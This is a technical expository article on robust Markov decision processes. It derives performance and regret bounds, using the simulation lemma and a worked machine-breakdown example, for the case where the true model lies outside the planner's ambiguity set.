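# Performance Bounds for Robust Policies When the True Model Lies Outside the Ambiguity Set

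## Robust planning and the assumption that the truth is in the set

Robust planning is the study of how to choose a course of action when the model behind the choice may be wrong. The best plan for a single estimate of how the world behaves may do badly if that estimate is off. The robust approach replaces the estimate with a set of candidate models and looks for the plan whose worst result over the set is as good as possible. Researchers have worked on this idea since the 1970s, and Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, list applications that include medical decisions, production planning and energy systems. The resulting plan has a guaranteed minimum performance, but only if the true model is among the candidates, and that condition can fail for ordinary reasons.

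### States, actions and value

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions with finitely many states and actions. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1. The transition kernel P gives the probability P(s'|s,a) that the next state is s'.

In this example, a machine is either Working or Broken. While it is Working, an operator can run it Fast, for a reward of 1 per step, or Slow, for a reward of 0.8 per step. Slow never breaks the machine, while Fast breaks it with probability q at each step. Broken is an absorbing state, so the machine never leaves it, and the reward there is 0 per step. The operator knows everything about this MDP except q.

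A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to each state, a = π(s). Its discounted value adds up the expected rewards and gives later ones less weight:

V(π, P) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over the random paths that π and P produce together, and the discount factor γ < 1 is the weight applied with each further step. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that 1 − γ can be read as the probability that the process stops at each step, with nothing earned afterwards. The process then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. This number is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of steps that matter. Because the reward at each step is at most 1, it is also an upper bound on the value of any policy.

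For the machine, let γ = 0.99, so the effective horizon is 100 steps. Slow has value 0.8 × 100 = 80. Fast gives a reward of 1 now and leaves a working machine with probability 1 − q, so its value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.99(1 − q)V, which gives V = 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − q)). When q = 0, V = 100.

### The worst case over a set

An ambiguity set U is the collection of transition kernels that the planner wants protection against. Very often it is a ball around a nominal model P̂, the planner's best estimate:

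U = { P : ‖P(·|s,a) − P̂(·|s,a)‖₁ ≤ ψ(s,a) for every s and a }

The double bars denote the L1 distance, which is the sum of absolute differences between two probability distributions, and ψ(s,a) is the radius that the planner allows for that state and action. In the machine example, U contains every kernel with q from 0 to 0.001. Around a nominal q of 0, this gives Fast an L1 radius of 0.002, because a breakdown probability of 0.001 raises the probability of Broken by 0.001 and lowers the probability of Working by the same amount. The radius is zero for every other state-action pair.

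A policy's worst-case value over U is the smallest V(π, P) that any kernel in the set produces. The robust policy π_U is the one with the best worst case, and the robust value is the worst case that it achieves:

V_U = max over π of [ min over P in U of V(π, P) ]

Papers often describe this as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an imagined opponent, called nature, then picks the most damaging kernel in the set. If the planner chooses Fast, nature picks q = 0.001, and the value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), about 91.0. If the planner chooses Slow, nature has no choice to make, and the value stays at 80. The robust policy therefore runs the machine Fast.

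### Rectangularity

The worst case is obvious when only one number is unknown, but in larger problems it can be very hard to find, even for a fixed policy. Grand-Clément presents a proof that shows why. There is a single action and only the starting state gives a reward, so the worst kernel is the one that most delays the return to that state. The kernel must follow a given map of permitted moves, and the probabilities of arriving in each state must add up to 1, just as the probabilities of leaving it do. This last condition ties the states together, since a choice made in one restricts the choices in the others. The worst kernel reaches the theoretical limit of delay exactly when the map contains a round trip that visits every state once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in general.

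Rectangularity removes the ties. A set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets U(s,a), one for each state and action, so that nature picks the worst next-state distribution for each pair without regard to its picks elsewhere. The long-run problem then breaks into small ones, and the robust value v(s) of starting in state s satisfies a one-step equation, the robust Bellman equation:

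v(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s,a) of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s') v(s') ]

A planner can start from any guess for v, substitute it into the right-hand side to get a new guess, and repeat. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the unique solution. The policy that takes the maximising action in each state under that solution is robust, and it needs neither randomisation nor any record of the past.

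The inner minimum is cheap too when the sets are L1 balls. As Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey, explain, nature sorts the possible next states by value, moves half the radius in probability onto the worst one, and takes that amount from the best ones. For the machine this means moving 0.001 from Working to Broken. With v(Working) = 91.0 and v(Broken) = 0, the Fast branch comes to 1 + 0.99 × 0.999 × 91.0 = 91.0 and the Slow branch to 0.8 + 0.99 × 91.0 = 90.9, so Fast wins at the fixed point as well, though by less than the gap between 91 and 80 might suggest. (The Slow branch here means one slow step and fast running ever after.)

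A looser version, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately for each state but not for each action, and the best policy may then have to randomise. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 result that these two forms are essentially the only ones that permit a general step-by-step solution. Rectangularity adds some pessimism, because nature can make every state-action pair bad at once, even where no single cause in the real system could do that.

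### The guarantee in one line

Write P* for the true model, the kernel that governs the environment where the policy actually runs. If P* is in U, then

V(π_U, P*) ≥ min over P in U of V(π_U, P) = V_U.

A policy's worst-case value is the minimum of its values over all kernels in the set, and P* is in the set, so the policy's value under P* is at least that minimum. This argument uses neither rectangularity nor the optimality of π_U, so it holds for any policy. For example, if the machine really breaks with probability 0.0004, Fast earns about 96, which is above the 91.0 that the planner counted on. With rectangularity, the guarantee also covers a true kernel that changes over time, as long as it stays inside the set. This follows from a result of Iyengar's, restated by Suilen and colleagues, that letting the kernel change from one step to the next does not lower the worst-case value.

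If P* is not on the list, the minimum still equals V_U, but it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on V(π_U, P*). The true value may be higher, slightly lower or close to zero. With q = 0.01, Fast is worth about 50, so the figure of 91.0 is false. Slow is worth 80, so the policy's regret, the gap between its value in the true model and the best value attainable there, is about 30.

Membership is sufficient but not necessary for the guarantee. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) gives a weaker condition. Let v be the policy's robust value function. The guarantee holds if, for each state and the action the policy takes there, the worst distribution in the set gives an expected v no higher than the true distribution does. Suppose that a mechanic sometimes repairs the broken machine. No kernel in U includes repairs, so P* is outside U, yet Fast still earns at least its robust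 value provided that q stays below 0.001. The guarantee can fail when P* sends more probability to bad states than any kernel in U does.

### How the truth ends up outside

Much of the literature assumes that the true model lies in the ambiguity set. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) describes the framework as assuming that the real system lies in a set around the simulator, and *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) starts from a known bound on the gap between the true and estimated kernels. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) is more careful and explicitly makes its lower bound conditional on membership in the set. It is harder to say where a bound on the gap between kernels would come from in practice.

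The most respectable answer is statistics. If n observed transitions from a state and action come from the true system, a planner can choose the radius so that the set is a confidence region, one that contains P* with probability at least 1 − δ. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, give the standard L1 formula for S states and A actions:

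ψ = √( (2/n) · log( S·A·2^S / δ ) )

The robust value is then a valid lower bound on true performance with probability at least 1 − δ. Planning with the estimated model alone does not always give this guarantee. Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, constructs a counterexample in which the value computed from the estimated model fails to bound the true performance at high confidence levels, however large the finite sample. But a confidence region can exclude the true model, and a planner with only one dataset cannot tell whether it has. Suppose the operator has logged 3,000 Fast steps without a breakdown. A machine with q = 0.001 survives that long with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, about 5 percent, so the log supports the set from 0 to 0.001 at the 95 percent level. A machine with q = 0.002, which lies outside that set, would still produce the same clean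 log about once in 400 tries.

That log also illustrates a harder problem, which is that a possible next state may never appear in the data. A transition of probability p stays unseen in N independent samples with probability (1 − p)^N. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses this fact in an impossibility argument. It considers two models that differ only in which of two actions can lead to a rare transition. If that transition does not occur, the data have the same distribution under both models, and no learning method can do better than guessing. When N is at most 1/(4p), the transition stays unseen with probability at least 3/4, so every method picks the wrong action with probability at least 3/8 in at least one of the two models.

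How the planner treats the unseen state then matters a great deal. Some constructions keep every kernel in U within the support of the nominal model, which is the set of next states to which that model gives positive probability. Sets built on the Kullback-Leibler divergence do this at any radius, whereas L1 balls do not, as *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) notes in the equivalent terms of total variation. Suilen and colleagues describe a related convention called graph preservation, often adopted to keep the computation manageable, which requires all kernels in the set to share the same possible transitions. Under this convention, a breakdown that nobody listed has probability zero in every candidate model.

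Even when the ambiguity set includes the unlisted state, an agent may be unable to learn how to act there. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) studies a nominal kernel that always keeps the agent in a good state, surrounded by a total-variation ball whose worst member sends the agent to a bad one. The set includes that transition, but an agent that learns only by acting in the nominal system never visits the bad state and so gets no data from it.

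Both difficulties arise even when the data come from the right system. Often the data come from a proxy, such as a simulator, a test bench or last year's customers. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, consider an agent that can practise only in a simulator whose dynamics are "reasonably close" to the real problem. A machine that breaks with probability 0.0005 on the bench may break with probability 0.01 in a dusty factory, and a million more steps on the bench would only make the estimate of 0.0005 more precise. Ramani bounds the loss of a robust policy that runs under a different distribution from the one that supplied its samples. The bound splits into a statistical part, which typically vanishes as the sample grows, and a mismatch part, which remains.

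More data can push the true kernel P* out of the set. Under the formula above, the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the set contracts around the proxy's kernel. Once the radius plus the remaining estimation error is smaller than the gap between proxy and target, P* is outside the set, and further sampling will not bring it back. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) notes that the right radius depends on whether the uncertainty comes from estimation or from misspecification at deployment. A planner who calibrates the radius only for estimation error in effect makes no allowance for misspecification.

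Finally, planners shrink sets on purpose because general-purpose confidence regions are large and produce overly cautious policies. For the machine, with two states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a radius of 0.062 after 3,000 clean Fast steps. That admits values of q up to 0.031, lowers Fast's robust value to about 25 and makes the robust policy switch to Slow. Lowering the limit on q to 0.001 this way would take about 2.9 million steps. Petrik and Russell call the solutions that such inequalities produce "too conservative to be practical". Results from Russel and colleagues support this. On RiverSwim, a small benchmark about swimming against a current, the guaranteed return at 95 percent confidence was 490 with the standard L1 set and 2,278 with an L1 set fitted to a Bayesian posterior.

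Some of the remedies keep the guarantee. The Bayesian set keeps it if the prior is sound. Petrik and Russell's method also keeps it, using their weaker condition to build sets that protect only the value functions that matter, without trying to contain P* at the full confidence level. Other remedies can lose it. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) mentions earlier proposals to let the radius fall as ρ/√n for a constant ρ, which doesn't ensure coverage at a chosen level unless ρ is picked for that purpose. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that a smaller set gives a tighter estimate, but only while the set is large enough for the coverage assumption to hold. A planner who tunes the radius until the policy looks reasonable has no particular reason to think the set is still large enough.

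### The distance from the truth to the set

To ask how much of the guarantee survives, one needs a measure of how far outside the truth lies. The natural choice is the distance from P* to the nearest kernel in the set, where the distance between two kernels is their largest L1 difference over states and actions:

d = min over P in U of [ max over s and a of ‖P*(·|s,a) − P(·|s,a)‖₁ ]

If U is closed, d is zero exactly when P* is in U, and d is at most 2, the L1 distance between two distributions with no outcome in common. For a rectangular set, the nearest kernel can be chosen separately for each state-action pair, so d is the largest of the distances from P*(·|s,a) to U(s,a). Roy and colleagues use the same kind of distance to compare two sets. Their algorithm uses a proxy set that ignores the requirement that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and they measure the proxy set's error by the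 largest L1 distance from one of its points to the nearest point of the true set.

In the machine example, only the Fast action is uncertain. When its breakdown probability q exceeds 0.001, the nearest kernel in U has q = 0.001, so d = 2(q − 0.001). The factory machine has q = 0.01, which gives d = 0.018 out of a maximum of 2.

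## How much value is lost just outside the set

Grand-Clément proves that a policy's value is a continuous function of the kernel, so the loss goes to zero as the true model's distance d from the set does. The proof uses the fact that the reward from the first H steps is a polynomial in finitely many transition probabilities, while all later reward adds at most γ^H/(1 − γ), which becomes negligible as H grows. But continuity doesn't show how fast the loss shrinks, which the planner needs to know. With γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01, out of a maximum of 2, can lower a policy's value by a third of the most it could earn.

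### From the robust value to the true value

Let P̄ be the kernel in U that is nearest to P*, so that the two are d apart. P̄ belongs to the set, so the robust policy earns at least V_U under it. P̄ is also close to P*, so the policy's values under these two kernels differ by at most some amount Loss(d), still to be found. Together these facts give the central bound:

V(π_U, P*) ≥ V(π_U, P̄) − Loss(d) ≥ V_U − Loss(d)

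For a rectangular set, P̄ is easy to build by choosing the nearest distribution state by state. The result is in U because a rectangular set contains every combination of its members' rows. P̄ need not be the worst kernel in U for the policy. If the policy's value under P̄ is higher than V_U, the bound is too low by the difference.

Loss(d) has to hold for every policy, not just for a typical one, because π_U is found by a search. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe how a strong optimiser finds and exploits small errors in a simulator, so that the policy with the best simulated score gets part of that score from the errors. They point out that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

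### The simulation lemma

Loss(d) comes from the simulation lemma, which bounds how much one policy's value can differ between two similar MDPs. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, for an agent that explores an unknown environment and plans with the part it has learned so far. Their version requires every transition probability and reward to be within α of its true value. To get values within ε, α must be of order (ε/(N·T·G))², where N is the number of states, T the number of steps that matter and G the largest return possible in T steps.

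Their proof shows that paths using a very improbable transition contribute little and sets them aside. On the remaining paths, it converts the additive error α into a small percentage error at each step. This was enough for a polynomial-time algorithm, but halving ε requires probabilities four times as accurate, which in their analysis takes sixteen times as many visits to each state.

The version in use today measures the error of a whole next-state distribution in L1, and the number of states drops out. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this change to a 2003 paper by Kakade, Kearns and Langford. When the rewards are known, the classical L1 form is

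Loss(d) = γd / (2(1 − γ)²)

The proof is a short recursion. Fix a policy, and write P(s'|s) for the probability of moving from s to s' under the action that the policy takes. Let v and v̄ be the policy's values under P* and P̄, and let e be the largest difference between them over all states. The reward in the current step is the same in both models and cancels, which leaves

v(s) − v̄(s) = γ Σ [P*(s'|s) − P̄(s'|s)] v(s') + γ Σ P̄(s'|s) [v(s') − v̄(s')]

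The sum weighted by P̄ is an average of differences that are each at most e, so it adds at most γe. In the other sum, the bracketed differences add up to zero over s', so subtracting a constant from v leaves the sum unchanged. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Subtracting the midpoint of that range leaves numbers no larger than 1/(2(1 − γ)), and the absolute differences that multiply them total at most d. Hence

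e ≤ γd / (2(1 − γ)) + γe

and solving for e gives the classical form.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is squared in the classical bound. One factor arises because a wrong transition can lose all the reward still to come, and the other because every step is another chance of a wrong transition. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that if each reward is off by at most ε, the bound grows by only ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in every reward can reduce the value by at most 1, while an L1 error of 0.01 in every transition distribution can reduce it by up to 49.5 under the classical formula. Luo and colleagues also connect the squared horizon to the common practice of simulating fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model.

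### Why the classical form overcounts

At γ = 0.99, the classical upper bound on the loss is 4,950 times d. For d = 0.1 the bound is 495, which is true but useless because no policy in this setting can lose more than 100.

Unrolling the recursion shows that the excess comes from counting the same probability as misplaced more than once. Moving from one distribution to another at L1 distance d means shifting d/2 of the probability. The recursion adds another d/2 at every step, so after t steps it has counted t·d/2 as misplaced. Summing this with the discount weights, Σ γᵗ · t·d/2, gives exactly γd/(2(1 − γ)²). With d = 0.1, the count reaches 1, which is all the probability there is, after 20 steps, and it reaches 5 after 100 steps.

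Roy and colleagues find a similar limit when they carry the error of their proxy set through the recursion. If β is the L1 distance from the proxy set to the intended one, the relative error of the robust solution is at most γβ/(1 − γ(1 + β)), but only when γ(1 + β) is below 1. At γ = 0.99, this result gives no bound once β exceeds about 0.0101.

The classical form is still widely used. For example, *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states it as the standard simulation lemma and uses it in a proof. A sharper bound is unnecessary there if the model error is small, because the overcount is then small too.

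### The overlap argument

Lobel and Parr avoid the overcount by tracking the probability on which the two models still agree. Define the overlap of two distributions p and p̄ as the sum of min(p(s), p̄(s)) over all states. Each distribution consists of the overlap plus a leftover part. The two leftovers have equal size and together make up the L1 distance, so

overlap = 1 − ‖p − p̄‖₁ / 2

Two kernels that are at most d apart therefore have an overlap of at least 1 − d/2 in every row.

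Now run the policy in both models from the same state. Let p_t(s) and p̄_t(s) be the probabilities of being in s after t steps, and let m_t(s) be the smaller of the two. At the start the overlap is 1. The probability of reaching s' at step t + 1 is a sum over the states s that could come before it, and each term is the probability of being in s times the probability of moving from s to s'. The smaller of two sums is at least the sum of the smaller terms, and the smaller of two products is at least the product of the smaller factors. This gives

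m_{t+1}(s') ≥ Σ over s of m_t(s) · min(P*(s'|s), P̄(s'|s))

Summing over s' turns the last factor into the overlap of a row, which is at least 1 − d/2. Each step therefore preserves at least that fraction of the overlap, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − d/2)ᵗ. The misplaced probability is at most 1 − (1 − d/2)ᵗ, which never exceeds 1.

To get from probabilities to values, suppose that the policy earns more in one model than in the other. The shared part m_t earns the same in both and cancels. At best, the leftover part in the better model earns a reward of 1 per step, and at worst the leftover part in the other model earns 0. The difference in value is therefore at most

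Σ γᵗ [1 − (1 − d/2)ᵗ] = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d/2))

This is the tight form, and Loss(d) means this form from here on. It is easier to compare with the classical one after setting x = γd/(2(1 − γ)), which is roughly the probability misplaced per step times the effective horizon. The classical loss is x/(1 − γ) and the tight loss is x/((1 + x)(1 − γ)), so the classical form is too large by a factor of 1 + x. At γ = 0.99 the values are:

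| Distance d | Classical loss | Tight loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | 495 (vacuous) | 83.2 |

For small d, the classical and tight bounds nearly agree, and Lobel and Parr show that the classical bound is the best linear approximation to the tight one near zero. The bounds diverge as x approaches 1. This happens at d ≈ 0.02, where the classical bound gives a loss of 100 and the tight bound gives about half that.

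### A leak into a state without reward

Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is the best possible by giving two models that attain it. One has two states, with a reward of 1 per step in the first and 0 in the second, and the system never leaves the state it starts in. The other is identical except that the system moves from the first state to the second with probability d/2 at each step. Starting from the first state, the values are 1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ(1 − d/2)), and their difference is exactly Loss(d).

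This pair is the machine running Fast, once with q = 0 and once with q = d/2. For a given d and γ, the most harmful small model error is one that leaves out a small chance of permanent breakdown. That chance has the same effect as heavier discounting, because it raises the probability of stopping at each step from 1 − γ to 1 − γ(1 − d/2). With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.018, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 53.

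The factory machine case differs slightly because the planner's set already allows for some breakdowns. At its distance of 0.018, Loss(d) is 47.1, so the bound guarantees the operator at least 91.0 − 47.1 = 43.9. Fast actually earns about 50.3, while Slow earns 80. The classical form of the bound would put the loss at 89.1 and guarantee only 1.9.

The gap of 6.4 between the guarantee and the actual result arises because the machine sometimes breaks under the nearest kernel as well. A higher breakdown rate causes no further loss when the machine is already broken, but the bound does not account for this.

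No formula that uses only V_U, d and γ can give a better guarantee, however. For example, a new machine might earn 0.83 per step during a trial period that ends with probability 0.009 at each step. Under the only kernel in U, it then earns 1 per step forever, but under the true kernel it then earns nothing. The two kernels are 0.018 apart, the robust value is 91.0 and the true value is 43.9, exactly the guaranteed minimum. Changing the trial reward gives such an example for any robust value between Loss(d) and 1/(1 − γ), so a better guarantee for the factory machine requires further knowledge of the problem.

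Most problems are much less severe than these. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compared the value error with the lemma's bound in a small engine-replacement problem, using 200 random seeds for each sample size. Only one of the four transition distributions was uncertain, the one for keeping a low-mileage engine. With 25 samples per state-action pair, the mean value error was 0.50 and the mean bound was 14.0. With 5,000 samples, they were 0.036 and 1.02.

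The bound was about 28 times the error in both cases. Overcounting cannot be the main reason for this gap, since it fades as the model error shrinks and the ratio did not. The likelier reason is that the lemma assumes any misplaced probability changes the value by the whole range of possible values, whereas the owner of a high-mileage engine can replace it, which limits the loss. Dann and colleagues describe an even more extreme case, an environment with a television showing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static matches the real transitions poorly but gives every policy exactly the right value.

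### Sets that are not rectangular

The central bound does not require rectangularity, only some kernel in U at distance d from the true kernel. But rectangularity affects d, because without it the nearest distributions for the individual states may not combine to form a kernel in U.

Suppose that the machine's steps alternate between day and night, and that the planner believes the two breakdown probabilities add up to exactly 0.001. Each is actually 0.001. The planner's belief allows either value separately, so every state-by-state distance is zero, but no kernel in the set has both. The nearest kernel splits the 0.001 evenly, and its distance from the truth is 0.001. A planner who measured the distance state by state would wrongly conclude that the guarantee holds in full.

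The usual remedy is to enlarge the set until it is rectangular, by letting nature choose in each state any distribution that the original set allows there. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) notes that a true model in the original set remains in the enlarged one, and that enlarging the set may lower the robust value but cannot raise it. If the true model is outside the original set, enlarging the set can also reduce the distance between them, in this case from 0.001 to zero.

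In the day-and-night example, running Fast has a worst-case value of 95.26 over the original set, and subtracting Loss(0.001) = 4.72 leaves a guarantee of 90.54. Over the relaxed set, the worst case is 90.99 and nothing needs to be subtracted, so relaxing the set does not lower the guarantee here. If the planner's belief had been right, relaxing the set would have lowered the guarantee by 4.27 points, from 95.26 to 90.99.

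There is also a practical reason to relax. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) restates the result that, without some structure in the set, even approximating a policy's worst-case value is NP-hard. A bound that starts from V_U is of little use to a planner who cannot compute V_U.

For general ambiguity sets, the best robust policy may also need memory. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions, one leading to a good state and the other to a bad one, and two candidate kernels that differ only in which action leads to which state. The best policy without memory chooses between the actions with equal probability at every visit, and its worst-case value at γ = 0.99 is about 24.9. Memory raises this to about 49.3, because the policy can choose at random once and use the outcome to pick the correct action from then on. The simulation lemma also covers policies with memory,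 since treating each possible history as a separate state leaves the L1 distances between next-step distributions unchanged.

### Regret and the size of the set

A guarantee of 43.9 tells the operator nothing about the 80 that Slow would have earned. For that, one needs a bound on regret.

Let π* be the best policy under the true model. Because π_U has the best worst case of all policies, V_U is at least the worst-case value of π*. Let P̃ be the kernel in U at which π* has its worst case, and let D be the diameter of U, the largest distance between any two kernels in the set. Going from P* to P̃ by way of P̄ covers a distance of at most d + D. The simulation lemma, applied this time to π*, then gives

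V_U ≥ V(π*, P̃) ≥ V(π*, P*) − Loss(d + D)

Combining this with the central bound yields

regret = V(π*, P*) − V(π_U, P*) ≤ Loss(d) + Loss(d + D)

When U contains a single kernel, D is zero and the bound becomes 2·Loss(d), which is Lobel and Parr's result for a policy optimised in an approximate model. When the true kernel is in U, d is zero and only Loss(D) remains. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) gives an earlier bound for that case. It assumes that the true kernel and the worst kernel are each within e(s,a) of the estimate, so they are at most 2e(s,a) apart. The proof weights these gaps by how often the optimal policy visits each state-action pair.

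The diameter term reflects the value a planner can lose by being cautious. With a large set, the planner may reject a good policy because of a kernel that is very different from the true one. But a larger set also protects against the models it adds, and that protection can matter a great deal. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* constructs a set of two models in which the optimal policy for one has a far lower worst-case value than the robust policy. The gap is of order 1/(1 − γ), so the non-robust policy's worst-case value is, in order of magnitude, no better than an arbitrary policy's.

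In the machine example, one can widen the set step by step by raising the upper limit on q. The true q stays at 0.01 throughout:

| Upper limit on q | Robust policy | V_U | d | D | Guaranteed value | Regret bound | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast | 100 | 0.020 | 0 | 50.3 | 99 | 50.3 |
| 0.001 | Fast | 91.0 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 43.9 | 97 | 50.3 |
| 0.003 | Slow | 80 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 39.1 | 91 | 80 |
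| 0.01 | Slow | 80 | 0 | 0.020 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.02 | Slow | 80 | 0 | 0.040 | 80 | 66 | 80 |

The regret bound is lowest when the set is just wide enough to include the true model. Until then, widening the set toward the true model reduces the distance d by as much as it increases the diameter D, so d + D stays the same and Loss(d) falls. Once the set includes the true model, d is zero and further widening raises the bound by increasing D. Widening the set away from the true model also raises the bound, because D increases and d doesn't change.

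Raising the limit from 0 to 0.001 moves the set closer to the truth but lowers the guaranteed value, because the robust value falls by 9.0 and Loss(d) falls by only 2.6. The operator still runs the machine Fast and earns 50.3. A wider set improves the result only if it changes the policy, which happens here when the limit passes about 0.0025. Above that limit, the operator runs the machine Slow and has no regret, even though the true q is four times that limit.

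With the limit at 0.003, the bounds guarantee only 39.1 and allow a regret of 91, although Slow earns 80 and is the best policy available. The model is wrong only about what happens when the machine runs Fast, so the error doesn't affect a policy that never runs it Fast. The bounds miss this because they use a single distance d, the maximum over all states and actions.

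## Why the location of the model error matters

The classical proof of the simulation lemma replaces the error in every state with the largest error in any state, and every difference in value with the largest possible one. Without those two replacements, the same argument gives an exact formula for how much a policy's value differs between two models, and the formula shows which errors contribute to that difference.

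### An exact formula for the difference

Fix a policy π and let P be any model of the environment, such as the kernel in U nearest to P*. Let v* and v_P be the policy's value functions under P* and P, and let P(s'|s) again refer to the action that π takes. As in the classical proof, the reward in the current step cancels. Adding and subtracting Σ P*(s'|s) v_P(s') then gives

v*(s) − v_P(s) = γ ε(s) + γ Σ P*(s'|s) [v*(s') − v_P(s')]

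ε(s) = Σ [P*(s'|s) − P(s'|s)] v_P(s')

The one-step error ε(s) compares the average value of the next state under the two kernels, using the model's value function for both. The last term is the original difference again, one step later, averaged over the states that the true environment leads to. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly pushes that term further into the future, where discounting makes it vanish. This leaves

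V(π, P*) − V(π, P) = γ Σ w(s) ε(s)

where w(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under P*. A visit at step t counts γᵗ, so the visits to all states add up to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Dann and colleagues prove this identity on the way to their version of the simulation lemma, and *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* has it in matrix form.

An error in a state that the policy never visits has weight zero. So does an error about an action that the policy never takes, which is why errors about Fast don't affect the value the model gives Slow. An error also has no effect if it only moves probability between states of equal value. Suppose a machine can break in two ways, with a seized gearbox or a snapped shaft, and both are permanent and worth 0. A model in which a seized gearbox turns into a snapped shaft at the next step is at the maximum distance from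 the truth, 2, yet it gives every policy exactly the right value. Errors of opposite sign can also offset each other, since the formula adds them with their signs.

### Two mistakes about a trap

A planner may know that Broken is permanent but leave out the transition that leads there. Suppose the true probability that Fast breaks the machine is 0.001 and the model sets it to 0. The distance is only 0.002. But the machine spends 91.0 discounted steps in Working, and at each step the model overstates the average value of the next state by 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. The loss is 0.99 × 91.0 × 0.1, or about 9.0.

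Now suppose that the planner knows the 0.001 breakdown probability but wrongly thinks that a mechanic always repairs the broken machine in one step. The model is exact for Working but as wrong as possible for Broken, because it sends all the probability to Working when all of it actually stays in Broken. In this model, Broken is worth 0.99 times as much as Working, so Fast has the value 1/(1 − 0.99 × (0.999 + 0.001 × 0.99)), about 99.9, and Broken is worth 98.9. The true value of Fast is 91.0, so the loss is 8.9. The identity gives the same number because the machine spends 9.0 discounted steps in Broken, and each contributes a one-step error of 98.9 − 99.9 = −1.0.

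| Planner's mistake | Distance | Discounted steps in the state the model gets wrong | Overstatement per step | Loss | Uniform bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the breakdown | 0.002 | 91.0 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Thinks Broken is temporary | 2 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 99 |

The distances differ by a factor of 1,000, but the losses differ by only about 1 percent. The uniform bound is exact for the error that leaves out a breakdown, and eleven times too high for the error that assumes a nonexistent mechanic.

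The second loss stays small because the machine seldom breaks. But how often it breaks depends on the policy, which the planner chooses using the faulty model. Suppose that Fast breaks the machine with probability 0.25 and the planner knows this. In the faulty model a repair is always one step away, so Fast appears to be worth 80.2, slightly more than Slow's 80. The planner therefore runs the machine Fast, and earns only 3.9. A planner who thinks a trap is harmless has little reason to avoid it, so the chosen policy may almost immediately reach a state that a sensible policy would rarely reach.

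Each mistake can also hide the benefit of correcting the other. If the true breakdown probability is 0.001 and the model omits both the breakdown and its permanence, the loss is 9.0, and the identity attributes 8.9 of it to Broken and 0.1 to Working. Correcting the model at Broken alone would not reduce the loss, because the model would still leave out the breakdown. Correcting it at Working alone would reduce the loss by only 0.1. The attribution is a poor guide to what to fix first because it uses the model's own values, and correcting part of the model changes them.

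### Bounds weighted by visits

Let e(s) be the L1 error of the model in state s, under the action that the policy takes there. The one-step error is at most e(s) times half the range of v_P, and that range is at most 1/(1 − γ). This gives a visit-weighted version of the simulation lemma, which Dann and colleagues also state:

|V(π, P*) − V(π, P)| ≤ γ/(2(1 − γ)) · Σ w(s) e(s)

If e(s) equals d everywhere, this is the classical bound. For the missing breakdown it gives 49.5 × 91.0 × 0.002 = 9.0, which is exact. For the imaginary mechanic it gives 49.5 × 9.0 × 2, about 892, which is far worse than the uniform bound's 99. Although the formula weights errors by visits, it still allows for a wrong transition to reduce the value by 100, while the two states in this model differ in value by only 1.0. The planner can compute v_P, and using its actual range in the bound reduces the figure to 8.9.

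The visits are harder to get because they are visits under P*, which the planner does not know. The planner also cannot substitute the visits that the model predicts. With the imaginary mechanic, the model predicts about 0.1 discounted steps in Broken instead of 9.0, and using that number in the identity would give a loss of 0.1.

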